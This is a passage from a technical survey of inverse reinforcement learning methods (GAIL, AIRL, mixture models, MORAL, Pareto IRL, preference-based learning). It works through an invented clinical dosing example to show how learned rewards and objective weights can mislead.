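Each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has copied the expert's policy. This is a stricter test than matching average scores. For example, if the state includes the day, giving a moderate dose today and none tomorrow produces a different occupancy measure from giving none today and a moderate dose tomorrow.

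Ho and Ermon prove that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning leads to exactly this match when it may use any reward function at all. The rewards are then Lagrange multipliers, one for each pair of state and action, just as the objective weights were multipliers on the average scores. An exact match is useless in practice, however. Most pairs never occur in a finite set of records, and the learner would have to avoid all of them. GAIL therefore minimises a smoother measure of the difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a classifier can estimate. The classifier is called the discriminator, and training repeats four steps:

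1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator D(s, a) to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the learner.
3. Give the learner a reward of −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is higher for actions that look more like the expert's.
4. Improve the policy a little on this reward, and return to step 1.

(Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the pair came from the learner. The method is the same.)

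"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tests GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, for every number of demonstrations tested. On the humanoid task it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning does worse because small errors take the policy into states that the demonstrations do not cover, where it makes larger errors. But on one task, moving an arm to a target, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

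### Why the reward disappears

For each state and action, the best discriminator maximises

ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy and ρ_π the learner's. Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ_E / D = ρ_π / (1 − D), so

D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

When the learner matches the expert, their occupancies are equal and D* is one half everywhere. The learner's reward is then log 2, or 0.69, for every action in every state. A constant reward ranks all policies equally or, if treatment can end early, ranks them only by how long treatment lasts.

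The treatment example shows what happens before that point. The expert is again the soft-optimal clinician with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, who waits with 9% of patients, gives 67% the moderate dose and 24% the high dose. The table shows the reward GAIL would give three different learners.

| Option | True reward | Learner chooses at random | Learner waits 5%, moderate 80%, high 15% | Learner matches the clinician |
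|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.24 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Moderate dose | 2 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| High dose | 1 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Against a random learner, the rewards are at least in the right order. Against the second learner, which gives the moderate dose too often, that dose has the lowest reward and waiting has the highest. This is the right correction for that learner, but if an analyst stopped there and trained a new policy on the same rewards, that policy would always wait.

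The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not classify GAIL as a full inverse reinforcement learning method, because GAIL does not recover the reward function.

### A discriminator that keeps the reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the form of the discriminator so that a reward survives. Their method, known as AIRL, uses

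D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the learner's own probability of taking the action. That probability is already known, so training adjusts only the function f. Finn and colleagues had proposed a similar discriminator for whole trajectories in 2016, but Fu and colleagues found that it learned poorly because estimates over whole trajectories were too noisy.

To see what f becomes, write each occupancy as the frequency of the state, d(s), times the probability of the action. Setting the new discriminator equal to D* then gives

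f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s) / d_π(s))

Once the learner matches the expert, the state frequencies are equal and the second term is zero, so f = log π_E. The discriminator still outputs one half everywhere, but f retains the reward because the formula for D already contains the learner's probabilities and f does not have to cancel them.

The learner's reward in AIRL is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. To maximise it, the learner collects as much f as possible while keeping its choices random, so it becomes soft-optimal for f.

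In the treatment example, f is the logarithm of the clinician's choice frequencies: −2.41 for waiting, −0.41 for the moderate dose and −1.41 for the high dose. Adding 2.41 to each gives 0, 2 and 1, the true rewards. Unlike GAIL's rewards, these do not depend on the learner's progress in training, because there is only one state and its frequency is the same under every policy.

But f is a single number for each option. The moderate dose's reward of 2 could be 3 points of benefit less 1 of harm, or 10 less 8. An analyst who knows each option's score on each objective can solve for the weights, as with maximum entropy, but this again requires a list of objectives. Without that list, larger samples do not help, because they only make the estimates of the three frequencies more precise.

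Like maximum-entropy fitting, AIRL has no finite answer if the expert never chooses one of the options. The documentation page *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* for imitation, a software library that implements the method, therefore warns that the expert policy must be stochastic.

### Separating the reward from the circumstances

In longer problems, f = log π_E is the advantage, the amount by which an action's long-run value exceeds the value of the state. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a reward must still be extracted from it. The advantage depends on where each action led in the expert's environment, so it can mislead when the same action leads somewhere else.

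Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state problem, restated here with two drugs. Drug A takes a patient to a good state with a reward of +1, drug B takes them to a bad state with a reward of −1, and after either one the patient returns to the start. A reward of +1 for prescribing A and −1 for prescribing B produces the same behaviour. If the manufacturer then swaps the labels, a policy computed from the reward on states switches to the drug labelled B, while a policy computed from the reward on prescriptions keeps choosing the drug labelled A, which now takes every patient to the bad state.

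The two rewards in this example differ by potential shaping, which adds a discounted difference of some function Φ of successive states:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel along any sequence of states, except for −Φ of the first state, which the agent cannot influence. Shaping therefore leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, so demonstrations from one environment cannot show whether a recovered reward contains shaping terms.

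AIRL deals with shaping by giving it a place of its own. It splits f into a reward g and a shaping term h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

With deterministic transitions and a true reward r that depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value of a state. If training has found the right f, the two expressions are equal, and rearranging them gives

[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)]

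The left side depends only on the current state, so the right side must be the same for every state that can follow it. Two states that can follow a common state therefore have the same V − h. If a chain of such links connects all the states, V − h is constant, so h is the value function up to a constant and g is the true reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues use the term "decomposability" for the requirement that all states be linked in this way.

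These assumptions are hard to meet with clinical data. Decomposability fails if records alternate strictly between morning and evening states, because no state leads to both kinds, so g can be too high by one amount in the morning and by another in the evening. Transitions are deterministic only if every patient in the same state responds to a drug in the same way. When responses vary, Fu and colleagues treat f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage, but their proof does not cover this case.

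The treatment example violates the assumption that reward depends only on the state, because benefit and harm depend on the dose, which is an action. All three options start from the same state, where g has a single value, so h has to account for the whole difference between them. An analyst could try to avoid this by defining benefit and harm in terms of the patient's later condition, such as blood pressure and kidney function the next day. That would work for effects that appear in the record, but not for the price of a drug or the discomfort of receiving it.

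### The original transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested the theory on small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward could depend only on the state. When it could also depend on the action, the recovered reward included shaping terms.

They then learned rewards in one simulated environment and used them to train new policies in another. In the first test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall had moved to block the old path. In the second, a four-legged robot called the "ant" had to run forwards after the experimenters had shrunk and disabled two of its legs. The table gives average scores over five runs, where higher is better.

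| Source of the new behaviour | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-trajectory method, reward on states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL policy, reused without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In 2017 this was strong evidence that restricting the reward to states matters. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal reliably, and only its ant moved forwards, using a new crawling gait. But the ant scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues also did not retrain a policy on GAIL's discriminator, so the GAIL row shows only that an old policy fails in a new environment.

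Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment stays the same between training and testing. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only reward, while the expert scored 1,811. One possible reason is that hand-written rewards for such robots often include a penalty for effort, which depends on the action, not just the state.

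Fu and colleagues also note that, late in training, the discriminator has recently been trained only on near-expert behaviour, so the reward can be inaccurate for bad behaviour and hard to use for training a new policy from scratch. They reduced the problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

### Later tests of transfer

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer more severely. They generated random problems with 20 states and 5 actions and gave each method 100 expert trajectories from a set of 10 environments that shared a reward but had different transition probabilities. They then measured the largest loss of value over 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives this loss multiplied by 100. The environments differed from each other about equally in one kind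 of training set and unevenly in the other.

| Method | Equally different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |

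GAIL did worst, as its theory would suggest. A reward learned in one environment also did worse than a cloned policy, although the usual reason to infer a reward is that it should transfer to new environments. Villin and colleagues explain that demonstrations from one environment determine only part of the reward, and the rest can matter in other environments. Demonstrations from several environments removed most of the loss in the first kind of training set. In the second kind, choosing environments for the information they would add also helped. The experiment did not include AIRL. Its simulated experts were exactly soft-optimal with a known level of randomness, so real demonstrations would probably be harder to learn from.

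*Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) tested AIRL on real records of 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. The researchers learned rewards from some ships, trained new agents from scratch on those fixed rewards, and counted how often the agents reached the destinations in voyages by other ships. Agents trained on AIRL's state-only g succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 59% for a simpler version of AIRL without the split into g and h, and 9% for random movement.

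GAIL's frozen discriminator scored 62%, better than its theory suggests, though results varied widely between runs. In practice, a discriminator never reaches the theoretical optimum exactly, and the information it retains can evidently be enough to guide a ship to port. However, reaching port is a lenient test because the inputs include the ship's position relative to its goal. The map and the effects of each move also stayed the same, so the test covered new agents and new voyages but not changed transitions.

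Other measures ranked the methods differently. A linear maximum-entropy reward produced the most realistic routes, typically within about 46 km of the real ones, whereas routes computed from the simpler AIRL reward were at least 12 times too long. But new agents trained on the linear reward reached their destinations only 17.5% of the time by the end of training, because they learned to loiter in areas of high reward. A sequence model with no reward predicted the next move best. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to judge a learned reward.

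On the standard simulated robots, newer methods transfer well under some conditions. *ConTraIRL* (2026) reports that its method and the earlier TraIRL both reached 96% to 98% of the expert's return when only the transitions changed. When the test also combined goals and transitions in new ways, TraIRL fell to between 50% and 57%, while the new method stayed at 93% or above.

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that alternating between the discriminator and the policy also often makes training unstable. They instead use a procedure guaranteed to steadily increase the likelihood of the demonstrations, and they report that it matches or beats leading methods at recovering rewards. This stability makes results easier to reproduce, but it does not remove the ambiguity about shaping.

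### Adding a learned norm to a known task

An adversarial reward can also serve as one objective among several. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assumes that the designer can write down the reward for the main task, r₀, but not the norms that people expect an agent to respect. AIRL learns a norm reward f from demonstrations, and the agent maximises the expected total of

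λ(f(s, a) − log π(a|s)) + (1 − λ) r₀(s, a)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the norms. The effect is to pursue the task while paying a penalty for departing from the behaviour that f describes.

Peschl tested this in a simulated burning warehouse. The agent earned the task reward by spending time on a particular square, which could represent calling the fire brigade. It could also save lost workers, who wandered around the building, by reaching them within 100 steps. Ten human demonstrations mainly showed how to find workers and ignored the square. After a million steps of training with λ = 0.1, the agent saved people and spent time on the square. Peschl describes the results as preliminary. The approach assumes that the demonstrated norms do not conflict, but a later method, MORAL, extends it to experts who disagree.

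The design learns the norm but not its weight, λ. Peschl tried several values, so the designer still set the trade-off. The value of λ greatly affects the policy in the treatment example if r₀ is the circulation score and f comes from the clinician's choices. For a single decision, the best policy chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(f + r₀(1 − λ)/λ). At λ = 0.9, patients get the moderate dose 65% of the time and the high dose 30%. Below λ = ⅔, the high dose becomes the most common choice, and at λ = 0.1 almost every patient gets it.

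The example also counts the benefit to circulation twice, because the clinician had already considered it when choosing the dose. Peschl avoided this problem by using demonstrations that ignored the main task. Hospital records contain no such demonstrations, because clinicians do not set aside the patient's recovery to demonstrate caution on its own.

### When the learner has only stored data

GAIL and AIRL both need new trajectories from the current policy in every round of training. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the experts on the true reward had needed. In a hospital, this would mean letting a half-trained policy treat patients. The Arctic study used stored voyages as demonstrations, but its agents could still practise on a map where every move had a deterministic result.

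One substitute is a simulator fitted to the records. Its errors can enter the reward through the second term in the formula for f, the logarithm of the ratio of state frequencies. Suppose recovery is twice as common in the records as in the simulator under any policy close to the clinician's. The discriminator can then distinguish the clinician's data by the frequency of recovery alone, and f rises by log 2, or 0.69, for every action in the recovered state. The simulator's error causes this increase, which could be mistaken for a preference of the clinician's.

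An analyst could also recover the reward without an adversary. At convergence f equals log π_E, which behavioural cloning estimates directly from the records, so the analyst could fit g and h to the recorded transitions under the same assumptions as before. Learning the reward this way requires no simulator, although computing and checking a new policy still requires some estimate of how patients respond. It also gives up the simulated runs that kept GAIL's policies close to the expert over long sequences.

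The estimate of f is least reliable for treatments that clinicians rarely chose. If 2 patients in 1,000 received a drug, the standard error of its log frequency is about 0.7, compared with a difference of 1 between the moderate and high doses in the example.

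## Experts who weigh the objectives differently

The methods described so far fit one reward to all the demonstrations. Hospital records usually combine the decisions of many clinicians. If those clinicians weigh benefit and harm differently, a single reward can misrepresent each of them.

Suppose two doctors each treat half of the patients in the treatment example. Doctor A weights circulation at 1 and harm at 0.2, while Doctor B weights them at 0.2 and 1. Both doctors are soft-optimal.

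| Option | A's reward | B's reward | A's choices | B's choices | Pooled choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 68.4% | 34% |
| Moderate dose | 5.6 | −0.8 | 23.1% | 30.7% | 27% |
| High dose | 6.8 | −4.4 | 76.8% | 0.8% | 39% |

An analyst who has only the pooled choices and assumes a single maximum-entropy expert would solve

log(0.27 / 0.34) = −0.23 = 6w₁ − 2w₂

log(0.39 / 0.34) = 0.14 = 8w₁ − 6w₂

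Subtracting the second equation from three times the first gives 10w₁ = −0.83, so w₁ is about −0.08 and w₂ is about −0.13. Because harm scores are negative, these weights describe a doctor who dislikes benefit and likes harm, although neither A nor B does. The fitted model still reproduces all three pooled frequencies, so comparing predicted with observed choices would not reveal the error.

The weights are negative because the moderate dose is the rarest choice. Waiting with half the patients and giving the other half the high dose averages (4, −3), and the moderate dose is better than this on both objectives. With positive weights, the moderate dose's reward must therefore exceed the average of the other two rewards, so a single soft-optimal doctor could never choose it least often.

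The error becomes dangerous when circumstances change. For the patient with failing kidneys, either dose does four times the usual harm. Doctor A would give this patient the high dose 23% of the time and doctor B almost never, but the pooled weights predict the high dose about 80% of the time.

### Sorting the demonstrations by expert

If the records identify the doctor, an analyst can fit each doctor's trajectories separately and recover both sets of weights. If they do not, the usual approach is a mixture model, which assumes that each trajectory came from one of K types of expert, each with its own weights. The analyst has to infer each type's weights, its share of the trajectories, and which trajectories it produced.

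Expectation-maximisation does this by alternating between two steps. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) traces its use in inverse reinforcement learning to work by Babes and colleagues in 2011. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, combine it with maximum-entropy fitting. In the expectation step, they compute the probability that type k produced trajectory ξᵢ, called the responsibility:

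qᵢₖ = pₖ P(ξᵢ | wₖ) / Σⱼ pⱼ P(ξᵢ | wⱼ)

where pₖ is the current estimate of the share of type k. In the maximisation step, they set pₖ to the average responsibility of type k and move its weights along the gradient

Σᵢ qᵢₖ (φ(ξᵢ) − expected scores under wₖ)

This is the maximum-entropy gradient with each trajectory counted in proportion to its responsibility. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

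With the true weights and equal shares, a high dose came from doctor A with probability 99%, and a decision to wait came from doctor B with probability 99.9%. A moderate dose has a 43% chance of having come from A, so it would count 0.43 towards A's gradient and 0.57 towards B's.

However, the algorithm could not have found the true weights from such data, even with a larger sample. Suppose doctors with weights of (1.05, 0.3) treated 54% of the patients and doctors with weights of (0.1, 0.85) treated the rest. Their pooled choices would match those in the table to within a tenth of a percentage point, but the second group weighs harm 8.5 times as heavily as benefit, compared with 5 times for B.

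The same problem arises in the Plackett–Luce model, which applies the same exponential formula to rankings. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that a mixture of k types is not identifiable when each ranking covers at most 2k − 1 options. Even if every doctor had ranked all three treatments, the rankings could fail to distinguish two types. Treatment records contain less information than rankings because they show only the doctor's first choice. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) implies that if each option has its own unrestricted value, first choices from one fixed set of options cannot identify two types, however many options there are.

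Repeated decisions by the same expert supply the missing information. If the analyst knows which patients shared a doctor, even without knowing who the doctor was, three patients per doctor are in principle enough to separate two types of doctor. Long trajectories also help because each contains many choices by one expert. Known scores help too if the patients vary, because the same few weights must then explain choices among many different sets of options.

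### Shared limits and separate preferences

Shah and colleagues also infer constraints, which they define as states that every expert must avoid whatever their preferences. No finite weight can express such a limit. The algorithm considers only states that no expert visited. Forbidding a state removes all trajectories through it from the model, which makes the remaining trajectories more probable. The algorithm repeatedly forbids the state that most increases the likelihood of the demonstrations, and stops when the largest possible increase falls below a threshold.

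Forbidding an unvisited state can never lower the likelihood, so the algorithm relies on the threshold to separate forbidden states from merely unpopular ones. Suppose no patient in the records received the high dose, and the fitted weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The model gives the high dose a probability of 24%, so forbidding it raises the log-likelihood by about 0.28 per patient. Shah and colleagues cite a usual threshold range of 0.01 to 2. The algorithm would classify the high dose as forbidden at 0.01 but not at 2.

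The method was tested on small grids with four kinds of terrain. Ten trajectories came from a simulated expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks, and neither could cross water. The algorithm received the 20 trajectories shuffled and unlabelled. It recovered the signs of both experts' main preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither expert had visited. These false constraints became more common with fewer demonstrations or a larger grid. In hospital records, a treatment might be absent because it was new or out of stock, and the algorithm could wrongly infer a safety rule from its absence.

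On a grid of 25 squares, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert. A further experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that this difference is not strong evidence for modelling the types separately. They ran their method with one type and with two on the same mixed demonstrations, and repeated the comparison for 50 random samples.

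| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood per trajectory | −203.732 | −203.699 |
| Mean squared error of constraints | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of inferred constraints that were real | 86% | 87% |
| Share of real constraints found | 94% | 96% |

Adding the second type made an average trajectory only about 3% more probable, a gain Shah and colleagues describe as systematic and statistically significant. The one-type version already had about a tenth of the earlier methods' error, so most of the advantage over those methods must come from something other than separating the experts. Separating them may still be useful, since two experts can share constraints and still need different policies.

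The analyst must also choose the number of types in advance. Choosing too few fits one distorted reward to different experts, and choosing too many splits a single expert's behaviour into redundant groups. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead lets the number change as the algorithm revisits each trajectory. Its reward network has a base that all types share and a separate part for each type.

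Tests on people's behaviour are rarer. *Estimation of Different Reward Functions Latent in Trajectory Data* (Saito and Arai, 2024) used expectation-maximisation to estimate several reward functions from the movements of people around airport gates. The main obstacle to using health records is that many mixture methods require a small set of discrete states, while a patient's record may contain hundreds of continuous measurements. *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (2023) handles continuous states by learning a policy for each group directly. These policies can show that groups of clinicians treat patients differently, but explaining the difference as a trade-off still requires the weights each group places on the objectives.

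### One reward per expert, then comparisons

When the demonstrations are labeled by expert, the analyst can learn each expert's reward separately and decide later how to combine them. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) first run AIRL on each expert's demonstrations to get one reward function fᵢ per expert. They then give each expert a weight vᵢ and train a policy on the weighted sum of the rewards, while a person compares pairs of trajectories that the policy produces. The weights vᵢ determine how much each expert counts, unlike objective weights, which determine how much benefit or harm counts.

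MORAL starts with all non-negative weights of length at most 1 equally likely. It assumes that the person prefers the first trajectory with probability

exp(v·f(τ₁)) / (exp(v·f(τ₁)) + exp(v·f(τ₂)))

where f(τ) lists the total reward of trajectory τ under each expert's function. Each answer updates the distribution over v by Bayes' rule, and the policy then trains on the average weights. To save questions, the algorithm looks for pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.

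Peschl and colleagues prove that, when the weights add up to 1, the resulting policy minimises a weighted sum of its Kullback–Leibler divergences from the experts' behaviour. The divergence from an expert is large when the policy often does something that the expert almost never does. In the treatment example, doctor A almost never waits and doctor B almost never gives the high dose. Weighting their rewards equally is equivalent to giving each of the two objectives a weight of 0.6. The resulting policy gives the moderate dose 72% of the time, whereas pooling the records made that dose the rarest choice.

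The first experiment resembled Peschl's burning warehouse, with six people to rescue and a designer's reward for time spent at a fire extinguisher. AIRL learned the reward for rescuing people from 50 synthetic demonstrations. After 25 comparisons, MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. After 1,000 comparisons, a standard method that learns one reward from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and spent 12 steps there. MORAL used far fewer comparisons, but it also had the demonstrations and the designer's reward, which the standard method did not.

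A larger experiment tested whether MORAL could adjust the balance between experts who disagreed. One simulated demonstrator helped people, the other cleaned tiles, and both avoided breaking vases, while the designer supplied a reward for delivering packages. With 25 comparisons per run, MORAL produced policies that mostly matched the requested ratios of deliveries, help and cleaning. Peschl and colleagues then left out the delivery reward and deliberately preferred trajectories with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both demonstrators avoided them and MORAL does not allow negative weights. This protects habits that all the experts share, but would also protect their shared mistakes.

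Programs gave all the answers in these experiments. Replacing a tenth of the answers with random ones sharply increased the mismatch with the requested ratios. Peschl and colleagues found that retraining a policy on the AIRL rewards reduced performance, which suggests that the rewards still depended on the states visited during the original training.

### Filling the gap between two experts

An analyst might want a range of policies for users to choose from rather than a single balance between objectives. In *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024) start with demonstrations from only two experts, each strongly favouring one objective. They aim to generate Pareto-optimal policies between the two without access to the true rewards.

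Mixing the two sets of demonstrations in different proportions does not achieve this. In the treatment example, the moderate dose makes up between 23% and 31% of any mixture of the doctors' records. If the weights instead move gradually from A's to B's, the high dose is best for the first quarter of the way, the moderate dose from there until seven eighths, and waiting after that. A reward between those of the two doctors can therefore favour a treatment that neither of them usually chose.

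Kim and colleagues do not know the objectives, so they cannot move the weights directly. They run AIRL on each expert and measure the distance between the two rewards with EPIC, a measure that ignores potential shaping. They then train a new reward with a penalty

β Σⱼ (εⱼ − d(r, rⱼ))²

where d(r, rⱼ) is the distance from the new reward r to an existing reward rⱼ, εⱼ is the target distance, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The two target distances add up to the distance between the existing rewards, and one of them is small, so the new reward lies between the two and close to one of them. Repeating the procedure from both ends fills in the range. Finally, a single network learns from all the resulting policies and accepts a preference as an input, so a user can choose a balance without retraining.

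Kim and colleagues measured the results by hypervolume, which here is the area of all score pairs that at least one policy matches or exceeds. In the table, the AIRL policies come from mixed demonstrations, and the last column shows results from a method trained on the true rewards.

| Task | AIRL | New method | New method, single network | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 5.01 | 5.37 | 5.89 | 6.06 |
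| Swimmer | 3.83 | 4.56 | 4.96 | 5.60 |
| Cheetah | 4.25 | 4.97 | 5.27 | 5.09 |
| Ant | 4.08 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 6.30 |
| Ant, two directions | 4.49 | 5.37 | 5.61 | 6.78 |

The new method beat AIRL on every task. Replacing EPIC with the mean squared difference between rewards as the distance measure reduced the hypervolume from 4.97 to 3.37 on the Cheetah task. With three objectives, however, the new rewards alone did no better than AIRL (1.87 against 1.88), and the improvement to 2.79 came from the single network.

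In a driving simulator, Kim and colleagues started from a comfortable style with no lane changes and a sporty style with two. One of the policies they generated drove at a moderate speed and changed lanes once. Such intermediate behaviour is easy to accept when a simulator can test it. But a treatment policy between two clinicians' styles could be one that no clinician has used, and medical records would then contain little evidence about its effects.

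### Learning several objectives from comparisons

Pairwise comparisons can replace demonstrations, and pooling then has a milder effect. Suppose doctors A and B each compare every pair of treatments many times. A prefers the moderate dose to the high dose 23% of the time and B 97%, which averages 60%. A single reward fitted to the pooled answers has weights of about 0.16 on circulation and 0.20 on harm. Both weights now have the right sign, and the moderate dose ranks first. But the weights are much smaller than either doctor's because the model treats the disagreement between two doctors with clear views as random error from a single indecisive doctor.

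In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Mu, Luan and Jia ask a teacher to choose between two trajectories under stated weights, for example with speed counting twice as much as safety. The program learns a separate reward for each objective from answers given under different weights, and a single policy can then serve any weighting. Mu and colleagues report results comparable to those of a policy trained on the true rewards. The method assumes that all the answers come from one consistent teacher. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025), Cherukuri and Lala assume that one hidden set of weights governs the answers. They derive a bound under which the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of objectives, but it does not cover teachers who disagree.

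*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) allows for conflicting teachers by learning a separate reward model from each teacher's answers. It then trains a population of policies, each balancing the teachers differently, and updates the rewards as new answers arrive. The paper tests the method on a lunar lander, two running robots and a robot arm, with two scripted teachers who disagree about matters such as speed and energy use.

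Policies trained on pooled answers, or on the average of the separately learned rewards, made little progress. LEMUR's policies came closest to those trained on the teachers' true rewards. MORAL improved early on one running task and then declined, which Adikari and colleagues attribute to its rewards staying fixed during policy training. LEMUR's hypervolume on that task was clearly higher than that of Mu and colleagues' method (3.67 million against 2.27 million), but on the other three tasks the two were within one standard deviation of each other.

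Adikari and colleagues' scoring favours methods that produce several policies. For each teacher, they count only the best result from any policy in the set, so LEMUR can satisfy the two teachers with different policies, while a method with a single policy has to satisfy both at once. The results show that LEMUR produces a good policy for each teacher, but not that any one of its policies suits both.

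LEMUR used 3,900 comparisons per teacher by default, although 260 were enough for adequate policies on one task, and it tolerated errors in up to 15% of the answers. In a trial with two human teachers, each answered 200 questions in under 30 minutes, and one of the resulting policies visibly balanced their preferences. Both teachers had co-written the paper, so the trial is weak evidence of how the method would work with clinicians who had never seen it.

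An expert comparing two treatments may also decline to choose because each is better in a different way. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) accept "incomparable" as an answer distinct from "equally good". In the treatment example, an expert might call the moderate and high doses incomparable but prefer the moderate dose to the dominated option scored (5, −3). The first answer shows that the objectives conflict, and the second shows that the moderate dose dominates the other option. An analyst can learn several objectives from such answers without asking for weights.

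This flexibility makes the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four possible answers sensibly has a convex loss function, so an algorithm may settle on a suboptimal solution. The analyst must also specify the number of objectives. Because the answers contain no weights, someone still has to choose among the Pareto-optimal policies.

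### Whose weights should the policy use?

Peschl and colleagues state that people cannot determine which values an agent should have through technical methods alone. In MORAL, the person who answers the comparisons makes that decision, even though several experts supplied the demonstrations. In LEMUR, the decision belongs to the people who choose from its set of policies. If a hospital needs one policy for everyone, it has to adopt a rule for combining the experts' views.

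The table gives the value of four policies in the treatment example according to each doctor's weights.

| Policy | Value to doctor A | Value to doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| High dose for everyone | 6.8 | −4.4 |
| Moderate dose for everyone | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| Wait with everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the pooled choices | 4.1 | −1.9 |

Both doctors would rather give everyone the moderate dose than copy the pooled choices. The moderate dose is a natural compromise because it scores only 1.2 points below A's favourite option under A's weights, and only 0.8 below B's favourite under B's weights. It is also the best option under the average of their weights. But that average weighs harm and benefit equally, which neither doctor does, and neither usually gives the moderate dose.

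The average also depends on facts that have little to do with whose view is better. If doctors like A treated more than three quarters of the patients, the average over patients would favour the high dose, so a change in staffing could change the recommended treatment. More consistent doctors also have larger weights, so they count for more in the average. If B had the same trade-off but weights of 2 and 10, the average with A's weights would be 1.5 and 5.1, and waiting would become the best option. Rescaling each doctor's weights to add up to 1 avoids this, but it also discards any difference in how strongly the doctors feel.

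Before combining the experts' weights, an analyst should find out why they differ. Doctor A may care less about harm than Doctor B, or may believe the drug is safer than the scores imply. If A is wrong about the drug, better evidence should settle the disagreement, and averaging the weights would build part of A's error into the policy.

If the doctors really do value outcomes differently, the patient has a better claim to decide than either of them. Shah and colleagues suggest cancer treatment as a future use of their method for this reason. Guidelines and toxicity limits apply to all patients, but some patients want to live as long as possible despite severe side effects, while others would accept a shorter life to avoid them. Policies recovered from clinicians could give patients a starting point for that choice, but they may not include the one a patient wants, because two doctors' records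 contain little information about trade-offs more extreme than their own.

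## Trade-offs that fixed weights cannot express

When experts disagree, weights fitted to their pooled demonstrations may describe none of them. The weights can also fail to describe a single, consistent expert if that expert's preferences are not a weighted sum of the objectives.

Suppose a clinician can give a patient in severe pain heavy, partial or no sedation, and scores each option for pain relief and alertness. The invented scores are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Partial sedation is Pareto-optimal because each of the other options is worse on one objective. But if the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, no non-negative weights w₁ and w₂ make partial sedation the best option. Its reward is 4(w₁ + w₂), while the better of the other two has a reward of 10 times the larger weight, which is at least 5(w₁ + w₂).

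A clinician who thinks patients need some of both could still reasonably prefer partial sedation. Suppose this clinician gives it to 80% of patients and each of the other options to 10%. A maximum-entropy fit has to solve

log(0.8 / 0.1) = 2.08 = −6w₁ + 4w₂

log(0.8 / 0.1) = 2.08 = 4w₁ − 6w₂

and both weights come out at −1.04. The fitted model reproduces the three frequencies exactly, but it describes a clinician who dislikes pain relief and dislikes alertness. If a better drug raised the scores of partial sedation from (4, 4) to (6, 6), the model would predict that its use falls from 80% to 6%.

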